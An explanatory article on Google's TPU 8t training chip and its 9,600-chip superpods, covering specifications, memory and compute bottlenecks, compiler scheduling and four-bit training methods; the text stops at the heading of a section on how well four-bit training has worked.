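# Google's TPU 8t training chip and its 9,600-chip superpods

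## What the TPU 8t is and how to read its specifications

The TPU 8t is a chip that Google designed for training large neural networks, which means setting their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour. TPU stands for Tensor Processing Unit, Google's name for its AI processors; a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. Google announced the 8t at its Google Cloud Next conference on 22 April 2026, together with the TPU 8i, a chip for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The two chips began the eighth TPU generation, following the seventh, Ironwood, from 2025.

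Training a leading model takes thousands of chips like the TPU 8t working on one job, so Google joins up to 9,600 of them by direct links into a single machine called a superpod. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, says the superpod has 121 exaflops of computing speed and two petabytes of shared memory.

### The published figures

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives the chip's arithmetic and memory figures. ITPro's conference report, *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), gives the two network rates.

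| Property | Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic rate | 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4 | Operations per second on four-bit numbers |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor in its package |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | Traffic between that memory and the processor |
| VMEM | 128 MB | Small, fast memory on the chip itself |
| ICI bandwidth | 19.2 Tb/s | Inter-chip interconnect, the direct links inside a superpod |
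| Scale-out bandwidth | 400 Gb/s | Network connection from each chip to other superpods |
| Superpod size | 9,600 chips | Largest group that the ICI joins |
| Superpod peak | 121 EFLOPS in FP4 | All chips together |
| Superpod HBM | 2 PB | All chips together |

FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second. A petaflops (PFLOPS) is 10^15 of them and an exaflops (EFLOPS) is 10^18. The superpod totals can be calculated from the chip's figures without running a superpod. Multiplying 12.6 PFLOPS by 9,600 chips gives 120,960 PFLOPS, or about 121 exaflops, and multiplying 216 GB by 9,600 gives 2.07 petabytes. All of these figures come from Google, and the peak rates are upper bounds. Reaching them would require every multiplier to do useful work in every clock cycle, which no real training run achieves.

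The bandwidth rows are easy to misread because memory bandwidth is usually given in bytes and network bandwidth in bits. At eight bits to the byte, 19.2 terabits per second is 2,400 gigabytes per second. That figure probably adds both directions together. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* describes 19.2 Tb/s as double Ironwood's rate, which puts Ironwood at 9.6 Tb/s. But *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists six links of 100 GB/s on each Ironwood chip, or 4.8 Tb/s in all. The paper explains that it counts one direction, whereas some makers count sending and receiving together. By the paper's method, a TPU 8t can send about 1,200 GB/s to its neighbours while receiving as much.

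### What training asks of the hardware

A training run repeats the same step many times. The model takes in a batch of examples and computes its predictions layer by layer. The software then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, a number for each parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would change the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

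Most of the arithmetic in such a step is matrix multiplication, since each layer multiplies a table of intermediate values by a table of parameters. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online book about running large models, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in multiplying matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations, because each of the N² results needs N multiplications and roughly as many additions.

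How fast a chip does arithmetic depends on the number format. A computer stores a number such as 0.0137 as a fraction and an exponent, like scientific notation, and the format sets how many bits go to each. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced for its TPUs, has eight bits of exponent and seven of fraction, while the older 16-bit standard, FP16, has five and ten. Google chose the wider exponent because range matters more than precision in neural networks, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Eight-bit (FP8) and four-bit (FP4) formats use fewer bits per number, which speeds up the arithmetic but loses precision. Ironwood's peak is 2,307 teraflops (10^12 operations per second) in BF16 and exactly twice that in FP8. A FLOPS figure therefore means little without its format, and the TPU 8t's headline rate is for FP4.

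Parameters and intermediate values start out in HBM and have to reach the multipliers before the chip can compute with them. The standard estimate, as in *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the same book, divides the number of operations by the peak rate to get the computing time, and the number of bytes by the bandwidth to get the transfer time. If the two overlap perfectly, the total time is the longer of the two. For the TPU 8t, the peak rate of 12.6 PFLOPS divided by the HBM bandwidth of 6,528 GB/s is about 1,930 operations per byte. Work that does fewer operations on each byte from HBM leaves the multipliers idle part of the time.

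Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this threshold. In FP4 a number takes half a byte, so two N-by-N input matrices take N² bytes in total, and multiplying them takes 2N operations per byte of input. Matrices with about a thousand rows and columns are therefore large enough, ignoring the time needed to write out the result. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one operation per byte, because each addition reads two half-byte numbers, so HBM traffic would hold the chip below a thousandth of its peak. The small VMEM matters partly because it lets data go through several steps on the chip without returning to HBM between them.

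The third demand is communication. The software splits the batch among many chips, and it also splits the model if it is too large for one chip. Chips that work on different examples compute different gradients, which the software must combine before it can update the parameters. It combines them with an all-reduce, which sums values across all the chips and gives every chip the result. Joint operations like this are called collectives. Other collectives gather pieces of a matrix from many chips or scatter the parts of a sum among them, and a training step may need them at every layer.

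Collectives also make the chips depend on one another, since a sum is incomplete until the slowest chip has contributed. At the launch, Vahdat told reporters that tens of thousands of chips may have to coordinate on a job, and that "if any one chip fails, computation stops" (TechTarget, *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*).

A collective runs much faster when all its chips are in the same superpod. Scale-up links join the chips inside a superpod into one tightly coupled group, while much slower scale-out links connect one superpod to another. Network rates such as the 400 Gb/s in the table normally count one direction, so each chip can send 50 GB/s to other superpods, compared with roughly 1,200 GB/s over the ICI inside its own, a difference of about 24 times. Software therefore keeps the heaviest exchanges inside a superpod where possible, which is easier when the superpod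 is bigger.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip's arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth and links can each become the bottleneck, so its rated speed is a poor guide to how long a job will take. *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), the book that contains the two chapters, gives the example of a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second that may reach only a tenth of that when it is moving parameters around in memory.

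Much of an engineer's work is closing this gap, often by running operations at the same time. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a guide on Google's developer forum, explains that a unit on Ironwood called the SparseCore can carry out collectives while the main cores keep multiplying. Only communication that doesn't overlap with arithmetic makes the step longer.

A training run's average speed is the peak FLOPS multiplied by two percentages, utilisation and goodput. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOPS that the run achieves while it is running, and goodput is the share of time in which the machine makes useful progress rather than recovering from a fault or waiting for a restart. For example, a run with 40% utilisation and 95% goodput (invented numbers) would average 38% of peak FLOPS. A run can have high goodput and still use only a small share of peak FLOPS.

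### From an inference card to Ironwood

Google began work on the first TPU in late 2013 and had it in service in 2015. It was a card that plugged into an ordinary server and could only do inference. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Google's Norman Jouppi (2025) recalls that by late 2014, while the first chip was still in fabrication, the team had realised that training was limiting the production of new models. Others thought a training chip would be too complicated, but the team decided to build one anyway, with a supercomputer around it. That was TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017 in groups of 256 chips. The groups grew to 1,024 chips with TPU v3 in 2018, 4,096 with v4 in 2021, 8,960 with v5p in 2023 and 9,216 with Ironwood in 2025. The basic design stayed much the same throughout, with two large cores per TPU, grids of multipliers, HBM and direct links between chips. Jouppi and colleagues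 put the growth in peak supercomputer speed from v2 to Ironwood at about 3,600 times, but that compares v2's BF16 rate with Ironwood's FP8 rate. Their figures give a gain of about 1,800 times when both rates are BF16, so the switch to the narrower format doubles the reported gain.

### Why Google split the generation

Google already had separate training and inference chips in its fourth TPU generation, although Vahdat and Lohmeyer's *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (2026) says that the eighth "for the first time includes two distinct chips". Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* repeated the claim. The earlier inference chip was the TPU v4i, which Google deployed in 2020, according to Patterson's *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing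 Units* (2022) lists it with TPU v1 as an inference design, and lists v2 to v4 as training designs. Jouppi and colleagues also describe Trillium, the sixth generation, as focused on inference, although Google Cloud sells it for both purposes. Google's engineers described the change more carefully in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. They said that the company had roughly alternated between inference and training chips and was now releasing one of each in the same year, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

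The technical case for separate training and inference chips is that the two jobs need different balances of arithmetic and memory bandwidth. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters involved from memory. If it is serving few users at once, it does little arithmetic on each parameter before it needs the next. Serving more users together makes better use of each read, but each user may wait longer. Training avoids this problem because thousands of tokens from the batch can share a single read. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* likewise states that training needs computing throughput and scale-up bandwidth, while real-time inference needs memory bandwidth and low latency (short delays). A chip built for both would have circuits that sit idle during one job or the other but still take up area and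 part of the power budget. ServeTheHome also reports this argument from the Hot Chips talk.

Chip projects take years, so Google had to guess at this demand early. Vahdat told ITPro that the company had worked on the pair for two years, after discussing with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, where future bottlenecks would lie.

The TPU 8i has a lower peak than the 8t, at 10.1 PFLOPS in FP4, but it has 288 GB of HBM at 8,601 GB/s and 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times the 8t's. Its memory bandwidth per unit of peak arithmetic is about 1.6 times that of the 8t. The extra on-chip memory can hold more of the model's working record of a conversation, so the chip accesses HBM less often. The two chips also use different networks. The 8t's superpod is a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each line of chips closes into a ring, and data may have to pass through many chips. Gupta and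 Mugazambi calculate that the longest route for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus is half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's network, Boardfly, puts four chips on a board, links eight boards into a group and joins up to 36 groups through optical switches, for a maximum of 1,152 chips. Up to 1,024 of these are active, and no two of them are more than seven hops apart. Short routes suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on any chip. The 8i also has a unit that speeds up collectives, and Google says it cuts their on-chip delay by up to five times.

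Vahdat wrote in the April announcement that "both chips", the 8t and the 8i, "can run various workloads", and Google has since built an inference product on the training chip. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two systems to the generation on 9 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but with AMD host processors instead of Google's Arm-based Axion and a Boardfly network instead of the torus. The 8tx is mainly for confidential inference, for governments and regulated companies that want their data isolated in hardware, though Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends it for small-scale training. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips on one package. Google's product page still marked all four systems "coming soon" in November.

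## The chip's computing units and memory

A TPU 8t package combines compute silicon that does the arithmetic, an I/O die that handles traffic on and off the chip, and stacks of HBM. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes one compute die, one I/O die and four HBM stacks. The count of four is probably wrong. According to ServeTheHome, Google showed the 8t with six stacks and the 8i with eight at Hot Chips, and the published figures fit six. The 8t's 216 GB divided among six stacks is 36 GB each, the same as the 8i's 288 GB divided among eight. Bandwidth per stack is also nearly the same, at 1,088 GB/s on the 8t and 1,075 GB/s on the 8i. If the 8t had only four stacks, each would need about 50% more capacity and bandwidth than a stack of the same type of memory on the 8i.

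The arithmetic happens in the TensorCore, which Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* defines as a block with one or more matrix multiply units (MXUs), a vector unit (the VPU) and a scalar unit, which handles control flow and calculates memory addresses. Google's training chips up to Ironwood had two TensorCores, but StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that the 8t has only one. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips slides gives no count, but it describes the 8t's block diagram as very similar to past designs, with only a few training-specific changes, which seems slightly at odds with the loss of a core.

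Other chips in the family make it more likely that the 8t has a single TensorCore. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes Ironwood as two compute dies that software treats as separate devices, with two TensorCores in all. The 8i also has two compute dies and two TensorCores. If the 8t has one compute die and follows the same pattern, it has one TensorCore, and programmers no longer need to divide work between two halves of a chip. Google's written specifications don't confirm this.

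Google also used AI models to help design the chips. ServeTheHome reports that the models reduced the 8t's power consumption and saved area on parts of both the 8t and the 8i, which left room for more computing cores. ServeTheHome gives no figures for the savings.

### One transformer layer, step by step

Most large language models are transformers, stacks of nearly identical layers. Each layer takes in a table with one row of numbers per token and produces another table of the same size. Its first half, attention, lets each token draw on information from other tokens. Its second half, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately. In simplified form, the work alternates between two units of the chip:

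| Step | Unit |
|---|---|
| Normalise: rescale each token's numbers to a standard range | VPU |
| Multiply by weights to get a query, a key and a value for each token | MXU |
| Multiply queries by keys to score how relevant the tokens are to one another | MXU |
| Softmax: turn each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one | VPU |
| Use the fractions to mix the values, then multiply by another weight matrix | MXU |
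| Add the result to the layer's input and normalise again | VPU |
| Multiply by the first feed-forward matrix | MXU |
| Apply a simple non-linear function to each number | VPU |
| Multiply by the second feed-forward matrix | MXU |
| Add the result to the running table | VPU |

Weights, the parameters in these matrices, start out in HBM. A weight matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers takes up about 34 MB in FP4, and at full HBM bandwidth the chip can copy it into VMEM in about 5 microseconds. The weights then move from VMEM into the MXU, the token values stream through, and the results go to the VPU for the next step. From there the results return to VMEM, where they can stay if the next operation needs them soon. Otherwise they go back to HBM.

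Software decides what goes into VMEM and when, whereas hardware decides what to keep in an ordinary processor's cache. A table of 8,192 tokens with 8,192 numbers each takes 134 MB in BF16, more than the 8t's 128 MB of VMEM, so software cuts large tables into blocks and loads the next block while the chip works on the current one. Training adds to the memory traffic because the backward pass needs many intermediate values from the forward pass, which the chip must either keep in HBM or compute again.

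### How the MXU reuses data

The MXU is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Each cell holds one weight. Token values enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while the running sums move down the columns and exit at the bottom.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 grid of cells multiplies two token rows, (5, 6) and (7, 8), by a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first number of each token row enters the upper row of cells. The second enters the lower row one cycle later, so that it arrives at the same time as the sum from above.

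| Cycle | Upper left, weight 1 | Upper right, weight 2 | Lower left, weight 3 | Lower right, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The bold numbers form the resulting matrix, with rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). The grid read eight numbers, four token values and four weights, and did eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both inputs for every multiplication would have made sixteen reads. The saving grows with the size of the grid. A 256 × 256 array reads each token value once and uses it in 256 multiplications, and it never sends the partial sums to memory.

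Systolic arrays save energy because arithmetic accounts for little of the energy an ordinary processor uses to multiply matrices. Jouppi explains that most of it goes into control logic and into reading on-chip memory and registers. An eight-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Jouppi estimates that a 256 × 256 systolic array uses each fetched number more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten. The cells need very little wiring because each connects directly to its neighbours. Researchers proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten them by the time Google built the first TPU.

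A systolic array needs long streams of data to keep its cells busy. In the example, each cell worked for only two of the four cycles because the grid had to fill and then drain. Sending M token rows through an N × N grid takes M + 2N − 2 cycles, and each cell works for M of them. In a 256 × 256 grid, the cells are therefore busy 33% of the time with 256 rows and 94% of the time with 8,192 rows. Starting the next block before the last one has drained removes most of the remaining idle time.

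Trillium and Ironwood have 256 × 256 arrays, while several earlier generations used 128 × 128. Google's specification table for the 8t does not list the size or number of the chip's arrays.

### Hiding the vector work

The VPU applies simple operations to many numbers at once. It handles softmax, normalisation and quantisation, which converts numbers to a narrower format such as FP4. These steps involve far less arithmetic than the matrix products, but they can still delay the MXU.

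Gupta and Mugazambi write that "more balanced" scaling of the VPU minimises "exposed vector operation time" on the 8t. Vector time is exposed when the MXU has to wait for the VPU instead of working at the same time. The VPU cannot start softmax on a block of scores until the MXU has computed them, but it can then work on that block while the MXU computes the next one.

As an example with invented times, suppose a layer needs 80 microseconds of matrix work and 60 of vector work, and software splits each into ten equal blocks.

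| Case | Matrix time (µs) | Vector time (µs) | Total (µs) | Exposed vector time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matrix work, then all vector work | 80 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Overlapped in ten blocks | 80 | 60 | 86 | 6 |
| Overlapped, MXU twice as fast | 40 | 60 | 64 | 24 |
| Overlapped, MXU and VPU twice as fast | 40 | 30 | 43 | 3 |

With overlap, only the vector work on the last block adds time. If a new chip doubles the speed of the MXU alone, the VPU becomes the bottleneck and the layer runs only about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the speed of both makes the layer run twice as fast. The 8t faces this problem because native FP4 doubles the MXU's throughput and also requires more quantisation. A faster MXU without a faster VPU would have improved the chip's headline throughput much more than its training speed. Gupta and Mugazambi give no vector throughput, so the size of Google's improvement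 to the VPU is unknown.

Software can also create overlap by rearranging the mathematics. Ibarra and colleagues describe an example from inference on Ironwood, in a type of layer that keeps a running state, a matrix S. For each token, the VPU added a correction to S, and the MXU then multiplied the updated state by a vector q to get the output. The MXU had to wait for the addition. But the correction is the product of two vectors, Δ and k, so the output can be written as:

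(S + Δkᵀ)q = Sq + Δ(kᵀq)

The MXU can compute Sq immediately, while the VPU updates the state for the next token. The remaining term takes little compute because kᵀq is a single number. The change raised the whole model's throughput by 2.8% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 4.5% with 512. Gains on the 8t may differ, since these are inference results from another chip.

### Irregular work on the SparseCore

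Some operations, such as looking up rows in an embedding table, consist mostly of finding and moving data. An embedding table stores a row of numbers for each word, video or product that a model handles. Recommendation models may have tables of hundreds of gigabytes or more, but each request needs only a few scattered rows.

The MXU could do such a lookup by multiplying the table by a row of zeros with a single 1 in it, but fetching 20 rows this way from a table with a million rows of 128 numbers would take about five billion operations to retrieve 2,560 numbers. The SparseCore instead reads the rows directly. According to StorageReview, it also has hardware for removing duplicate lookups and combining the fetched rows.

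Mixture-of-experts models have a similar access pattern. A small part of the model scores the experts for each token and selects the best few. The system must then sort the tokens by expert, send them to the chips that hold those experts, and bring back the results to be added in the right proportions. According to StorageReview, the SparseCore can do the sorting and rearranging while the MXU does the experts' matrix products. Google's JAX software also lets each chip send a different amount of data to every other chip, which is necessary because the number of tokens per expert changes at every step.

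The SparseCore's third use is communication between chips. Gupta and Mugazambi write that in the 8t, as in Ironwood, it takes over collective operations, including all-gathers, in which every chip collects pieces of data from all the others. It is particularly useful when an all-gather depends on the data itself, as in expert routing.

The best evidence of how much this helps comes from inference on Ironwood, which has four SparseCores per chip. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers moved a reduce-scatter to the SparseCore and overlapped its stages. A reduce-scatter adds up data from many chips and leaves each chip with one part of the sum. Throughput rose by 4% to 14% for long prompts with short answers, and by 26% for short prompts with long answers and 512 simultaneous requests. These figures include the gain from using Ironwood's fast link between its two dies, which a chip with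 a single compute die would not have.

Handing work to the SparseCore takes time, and for small jobs this can exceed the time saved. Engineers therefore set a size threshold for Ironwood and kept collectives below it on the TensorCore, which raised throughput by 3% to 6%. For small batches, they went back to rearranging tokens by multiplying with matrices of zeros and ones. That gained 5% to 7%, because the MXU finished the extra arithmetic faster than the general routing software could organise the data.

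Gupta and Mugazambi's comparison table also lists an "LLM Decoder Engine" as a special feature of the 8t, but their article doesn't explain it, and heise online only repeats the name. "Decoder" could refer to text generation, to the unpacking of compressed data, or to decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models. The engine may be a new circuit or just a new name for existing ones. No published performance figure depends on it.

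### When HBM limits the speed

The 8t's balance point, its peak FP4 rate divided by its HBM bandwidth, is about 1,930 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of workloads that do fewer operations per byte moved to or from HBM, and arithmetic limits those that do more.

The same weight matrix can fall on either side, depending on how many tokens share it. The table below uses the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix from earlier, with weights and token values in FP4 and results in BF16. Each number is assumed to move between HBM and VMEM only once. This is possible even in the larger case because the weights and token values take 34 MB each, so both fit in VMEM with room for blocks of results.

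| | 8,192 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.10 × 10^12 | 3.44 × 10^10 |
| HBM traffic | 201 MB | 38.8 MB |
| Operations per byte | about 5,460 | about 890 |
| Time for arithmetic at peak rate | 87 µs | 2.7 µs |
| Time for traffic at full bandwidth | 31 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Highest possible share of peak FLOPS | 100% | 46% |

For 256 tokens, nearly all the traffic is the weight matrix, and the MXU is idle more than half the time. The break-even point for this matrix is about 680 tokens. Ordinary training steps give each chip thousands of tokens, so their large matrix products are well above that.

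Mixture-of-experts models can fall below this threshold. If 8,192 tokens each go to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives 256 tokens on average, as in the right-hand column. Software can avoid this by placing different experts on different chips and sending each expert tokens from many chips. This gives each weight matrix more tokens but adds network traffic.

Keeping data in VMEM also reduces traffic. The result accounts for 134 MB of the 201 MB in the left-hand column. If the next step can work with FP4, the VPU can convert the result to FP4 before it leaves VMEM, which shrinks it to 34 MB and halves the total traffic.

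The balance point of 1,930 operations per byte applies only to FP4. xpu.pub points out that Google has withheld the 8t's throughput in other formats. The claim that FP4 doubles MXU throughput implies that FP8 runs at half the FP4 rate. If so, the FP8 balance point is about 965 operations per byte. But each FP8 number takes twice as many bytes as an FP4 number, so if the results also take twice as many bytes, a matrix product needs the same number of tokens to reach the balance point in either format.

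### Planning the work ahead of time

A compiler called XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) plans a TPU's work before the program runs, whereas a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, does much of its scheduling during the run. XLA takes the whole computation, written in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, and sets where each table of numbers will be and when each operation and collective will start. It also fuses operations, so that a multiplication and the vector steps after it can run together without writing the intermediate results to HBM and reading them back.

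This division of labour goes back to TPU v2. Jouppi recalls that the team chose a processor design whose instructions each contain eight operations, because the compiler could schedule several per cycle. At Hot Chips, Google again said that its compiler and hardware teams work closely together, aiming to do as little as possible at run time.

StorageReview argues that advance planning makes timing predictable. A cache doesn't always hold the data a program needs, so the same operation can take longer on some chips than on others. These small delays add up when thousands of chips have to wait for one another in a collective. Without such a cache, chips running the same program should stay more closely in step, though StorageReview gives no measurements of the effect.

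The compiler's plan isn't always the fastest, so engineers write some of the most important routines, called kernels, themselves. They can use Pallas, Google's language for controlling the hardware from Python. Gupta and Mugazambi recommend it to get the best performance from the 8t's SparseCore. A typical Pallas kernel uses double buffering, which means it fetches one block of data into VMEM while the chip computes with another.

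Block size can greatly affect throughput. Ibarra and colleagues describe an attention kernel on Ironwood that fetched data for about 16,000 tokens at a time and computed with all of it at once, which left hardly any VMEM for fetching ahead. When engineers reduced the computing block to 4,000 tokens and left the fetching block unchanged, throughput on a small model rose from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second on the same hardware.

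### Awkward shapes and scattered zeros

Planning in advance is hardest when the size of the data isn't known. Software can prepare programs for several fixed sizes and fill the unused space with padding. Padding reduces efficiency more in inference than in training, because the number of users changes from moment to moment, while engineers can fix the batch size and text length of a training run before it starts. In one of the tests that Ibarra and colleagues describe, scheduling for the actual number of requests instead of the maximum raised Ironwood's throughput by 8%.

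Some padding comes from the model's own dimensions. Transformers divide attention into parallel "heads", each of which works with a fixed number of values per token. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses 128. This fills half the width of Ironwood's 256 × 256 array, so the attention products can reach at most 50% of the MXU's peak. With heads of 64 values, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the limit is 25%. Kernels that pack the data more tightly can reduce other kinds of padding, but they take time to write. GPUs multiply in smaller tiles and waste much less capacity on such shapes. A company that designs a model for TPUs can choose dimensions that fit the array, so the problem mostly affects models designed for other hardware.

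Multiplying by zero is another source of wasted work. Many trained networks still perform well after engineers set a large share of their weights to zero, and in principle a chip could skip the multiplications that use those weights. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have supported a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, which doubles their rated speed. StorageReview explains that a systolic array can't easily do the same because numbers move through it in lockstep and every cell computes in every cycle.

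The compiler can skip a tile that contains only zeros, but scattered zeros almost never fill a whole tile. Even if 99% of the weights were zero, at random positions, the chance that a 256 × 256 tile contained only zeros would be about 1 in 10^286.

Amazon has shown that a systolic array can skip zeros if it has extra hardware. Its Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips store only the non-zero weights and a map of their positions. A decompressor in front of the array uses the map to send each token value to the right cell, so the array keeps running at full speed. Such circuits take up chip area and add some delay. StorageReview describes Google's decision to leave them out as deliberate.

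## Training in four-bit arithmetic

The superpod's 121 exaflops is an FP4 rate, so a training run gets close to it only if nearly all of its matrix multiplication can use four-bit numbers. Training with such numbers takes considerable care because four bits allow only 16 patterns.

### What four bits can hold

The most common four-bit format, E2M1, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Magnitudes below 0.25 round to zero, and those above 6 are out of range.

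The numbers in a neural network rarely fall in this range, so software first divides them by a scale. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single very large number would push most of the others to zero. Current formats therefore give each small block of numbers its own scale, usually chosen so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. A block of four numbers shows the effect:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
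| Original numbers | 0.12 | −0.7 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Divided by the scale, 2.9/6 ≈ 0.483 | 0.248 | −1.448 | 6 | 0.641 |
| Nearest E2M1 value | 0 | −1.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by the scale again | 0 | −0.725 | 2.9 | 0.242 |

The largest number comes back exactly, −0.7 is off by 4% and 0.31 by 22%, and the smallest number is lost.

Nvidia's chips use two block formats. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 numbers share an eight-bit scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an eight-bit scale that can also take values between the powers of two, and a second, 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix. With its share of the block scale, each number takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4.

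Power-of-two scales can waste part of the range. If the largest number in the example were 3.1, the ideal scale would be 0.517, but MXFP4 software would normally round it up to 1 to avoid overflow. The 3.1 would then become 3, and the values 4 and 6 would go unused. Numbers below 0.25 would become zero, whereas with the ideal scale only those below 0.13 would.

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in MXFP4, NVFP4 and BF16. It then compared the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. The loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16. Closing the gap between the two four-bit formats took 36% more tokens with MXFP4, so a difference of one percentage point can mean much more computing time.

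### A training step in mixed precision

Most of the matrix multiplication in a training step takes place in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. Each linear layer needs three products. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradients arriving from the next layer by the weights, to get the gradients for the previous layer, and by the saved inputs, to get the gradients of the weights themselves. In Nvidia's recipe, both matrices in each of these products are in FP4, while most other parts of the step use BF16 or FP32, a 32-bit format:

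| Stage | FP4 | Higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Inputs and weights of most linear layers | Results of the products, attention scores, softmax, normalisation, embeddings, a few sensitive linear layers |
| Backward pass | Arriving gradients, weights and saved inputs of the same linear layers | Results of the products, and the same exceptions as in the forward pass |
| Adding up weight gradients across chips | None | Weight gradients, in FP32 |
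| Updating the weights | None | Master weights and optimiser state, in FP32 |

Keeping softmax and normalisation in higher precision slows training only slightly. Doing the same for the matrix multiplications in attention slows it more, and their share of the work grows with the length of the text, so a model that trains on long documents gains less from FP4.

The master copy of the weights has to be precise because each update is tiny. Suppose a weight and its scale are both 1, and each step should raise the weight by 0.001. The E2M1 values on either side of 1 are 0.5 and 1.5, so if the chip stored only the four-bit weight, every update would round back to 1. The same would happen in BF16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.008. An FP32 copy keeps each small change. After just over 250 steps, the master weight passes 1.25, and the chip rounds it to 1.5 when it makes the four-bit copy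 for the next step.

Using FP4 in training saves little memory per parameter, because most of that memory typically holds FP32 numbers. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, typically keeps two running averages for every parameter. With the master weight and the gradient, that makes four FP32 numbers, or 16 bytes, per parameter. Replacing a BF16 working copy of the weights with an NVFP4 one cuts the total from 18 bytes to about 16.6, a saving of 8%.

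### Stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms

Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.2 into 2. If many gradients are slightly above 2, the errors all have the same sign and add up. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It turns 2.2 into 2 80% of the time and into 3 20% of the time, so the average is still 2.2. The typical error on a single number is larger, 0.32 instead of 0.2, but over many numbers the errors tend to cancel.

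This trade suits gradients because training adds them up over many examples. Nvidia found stochastic rounding of the gradients essential for a 12-billion-parameter model. When it rounded weights or layer inputs the same way in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, meaning the loss began to rise instead of fall.

Hadamard transforms deal with outliers, the few very large numbers that force a coarse scale on the rest of their block. The transform replaces the numbers in a block with sums and differences of all of them, which spreads the outlier across the block. For four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, it computes half of each of these:

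*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, *a* − *b* + *c* − *d*, *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*, *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*

The transform turns the example block of 0.12, −0.7, 2.9 and 0.31 into 1.315, 1.705, −1.895 and −0.885, with no outlier and nothing close to zero. If software rounds these numbers to FP4 and reverses the transform, it gets 0.158, −0.790, 3.000 and 0.158. The smallest number no longer rounds to zero, but the other three are less accurate than they would be without the transform, and the total squared error is about twice as large. The transform can therefore reduce accuracy when the outliers are mild.

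The chip doesn't need to reverse the transform in a matrix product, because the two transforms cancel if both matrices are transformed along the dimension that the product sums over. Nvidia also flips some signs at random beforehand, so that regular patterns in the data are less likely to line up with the transform. It transforms 16 numbers at a time, and only for the product that gives the weight gradients. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, transforming the inputs of either of the other two products increased the loss.

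The backward pass uses the weight matrix with rows and columns exchanged, so a block that runs along a row in one pass runs along a column in the other. The same weight can then round to two different values, so the gradients are computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. Nvidia avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale.

### How well four-bit training has worked

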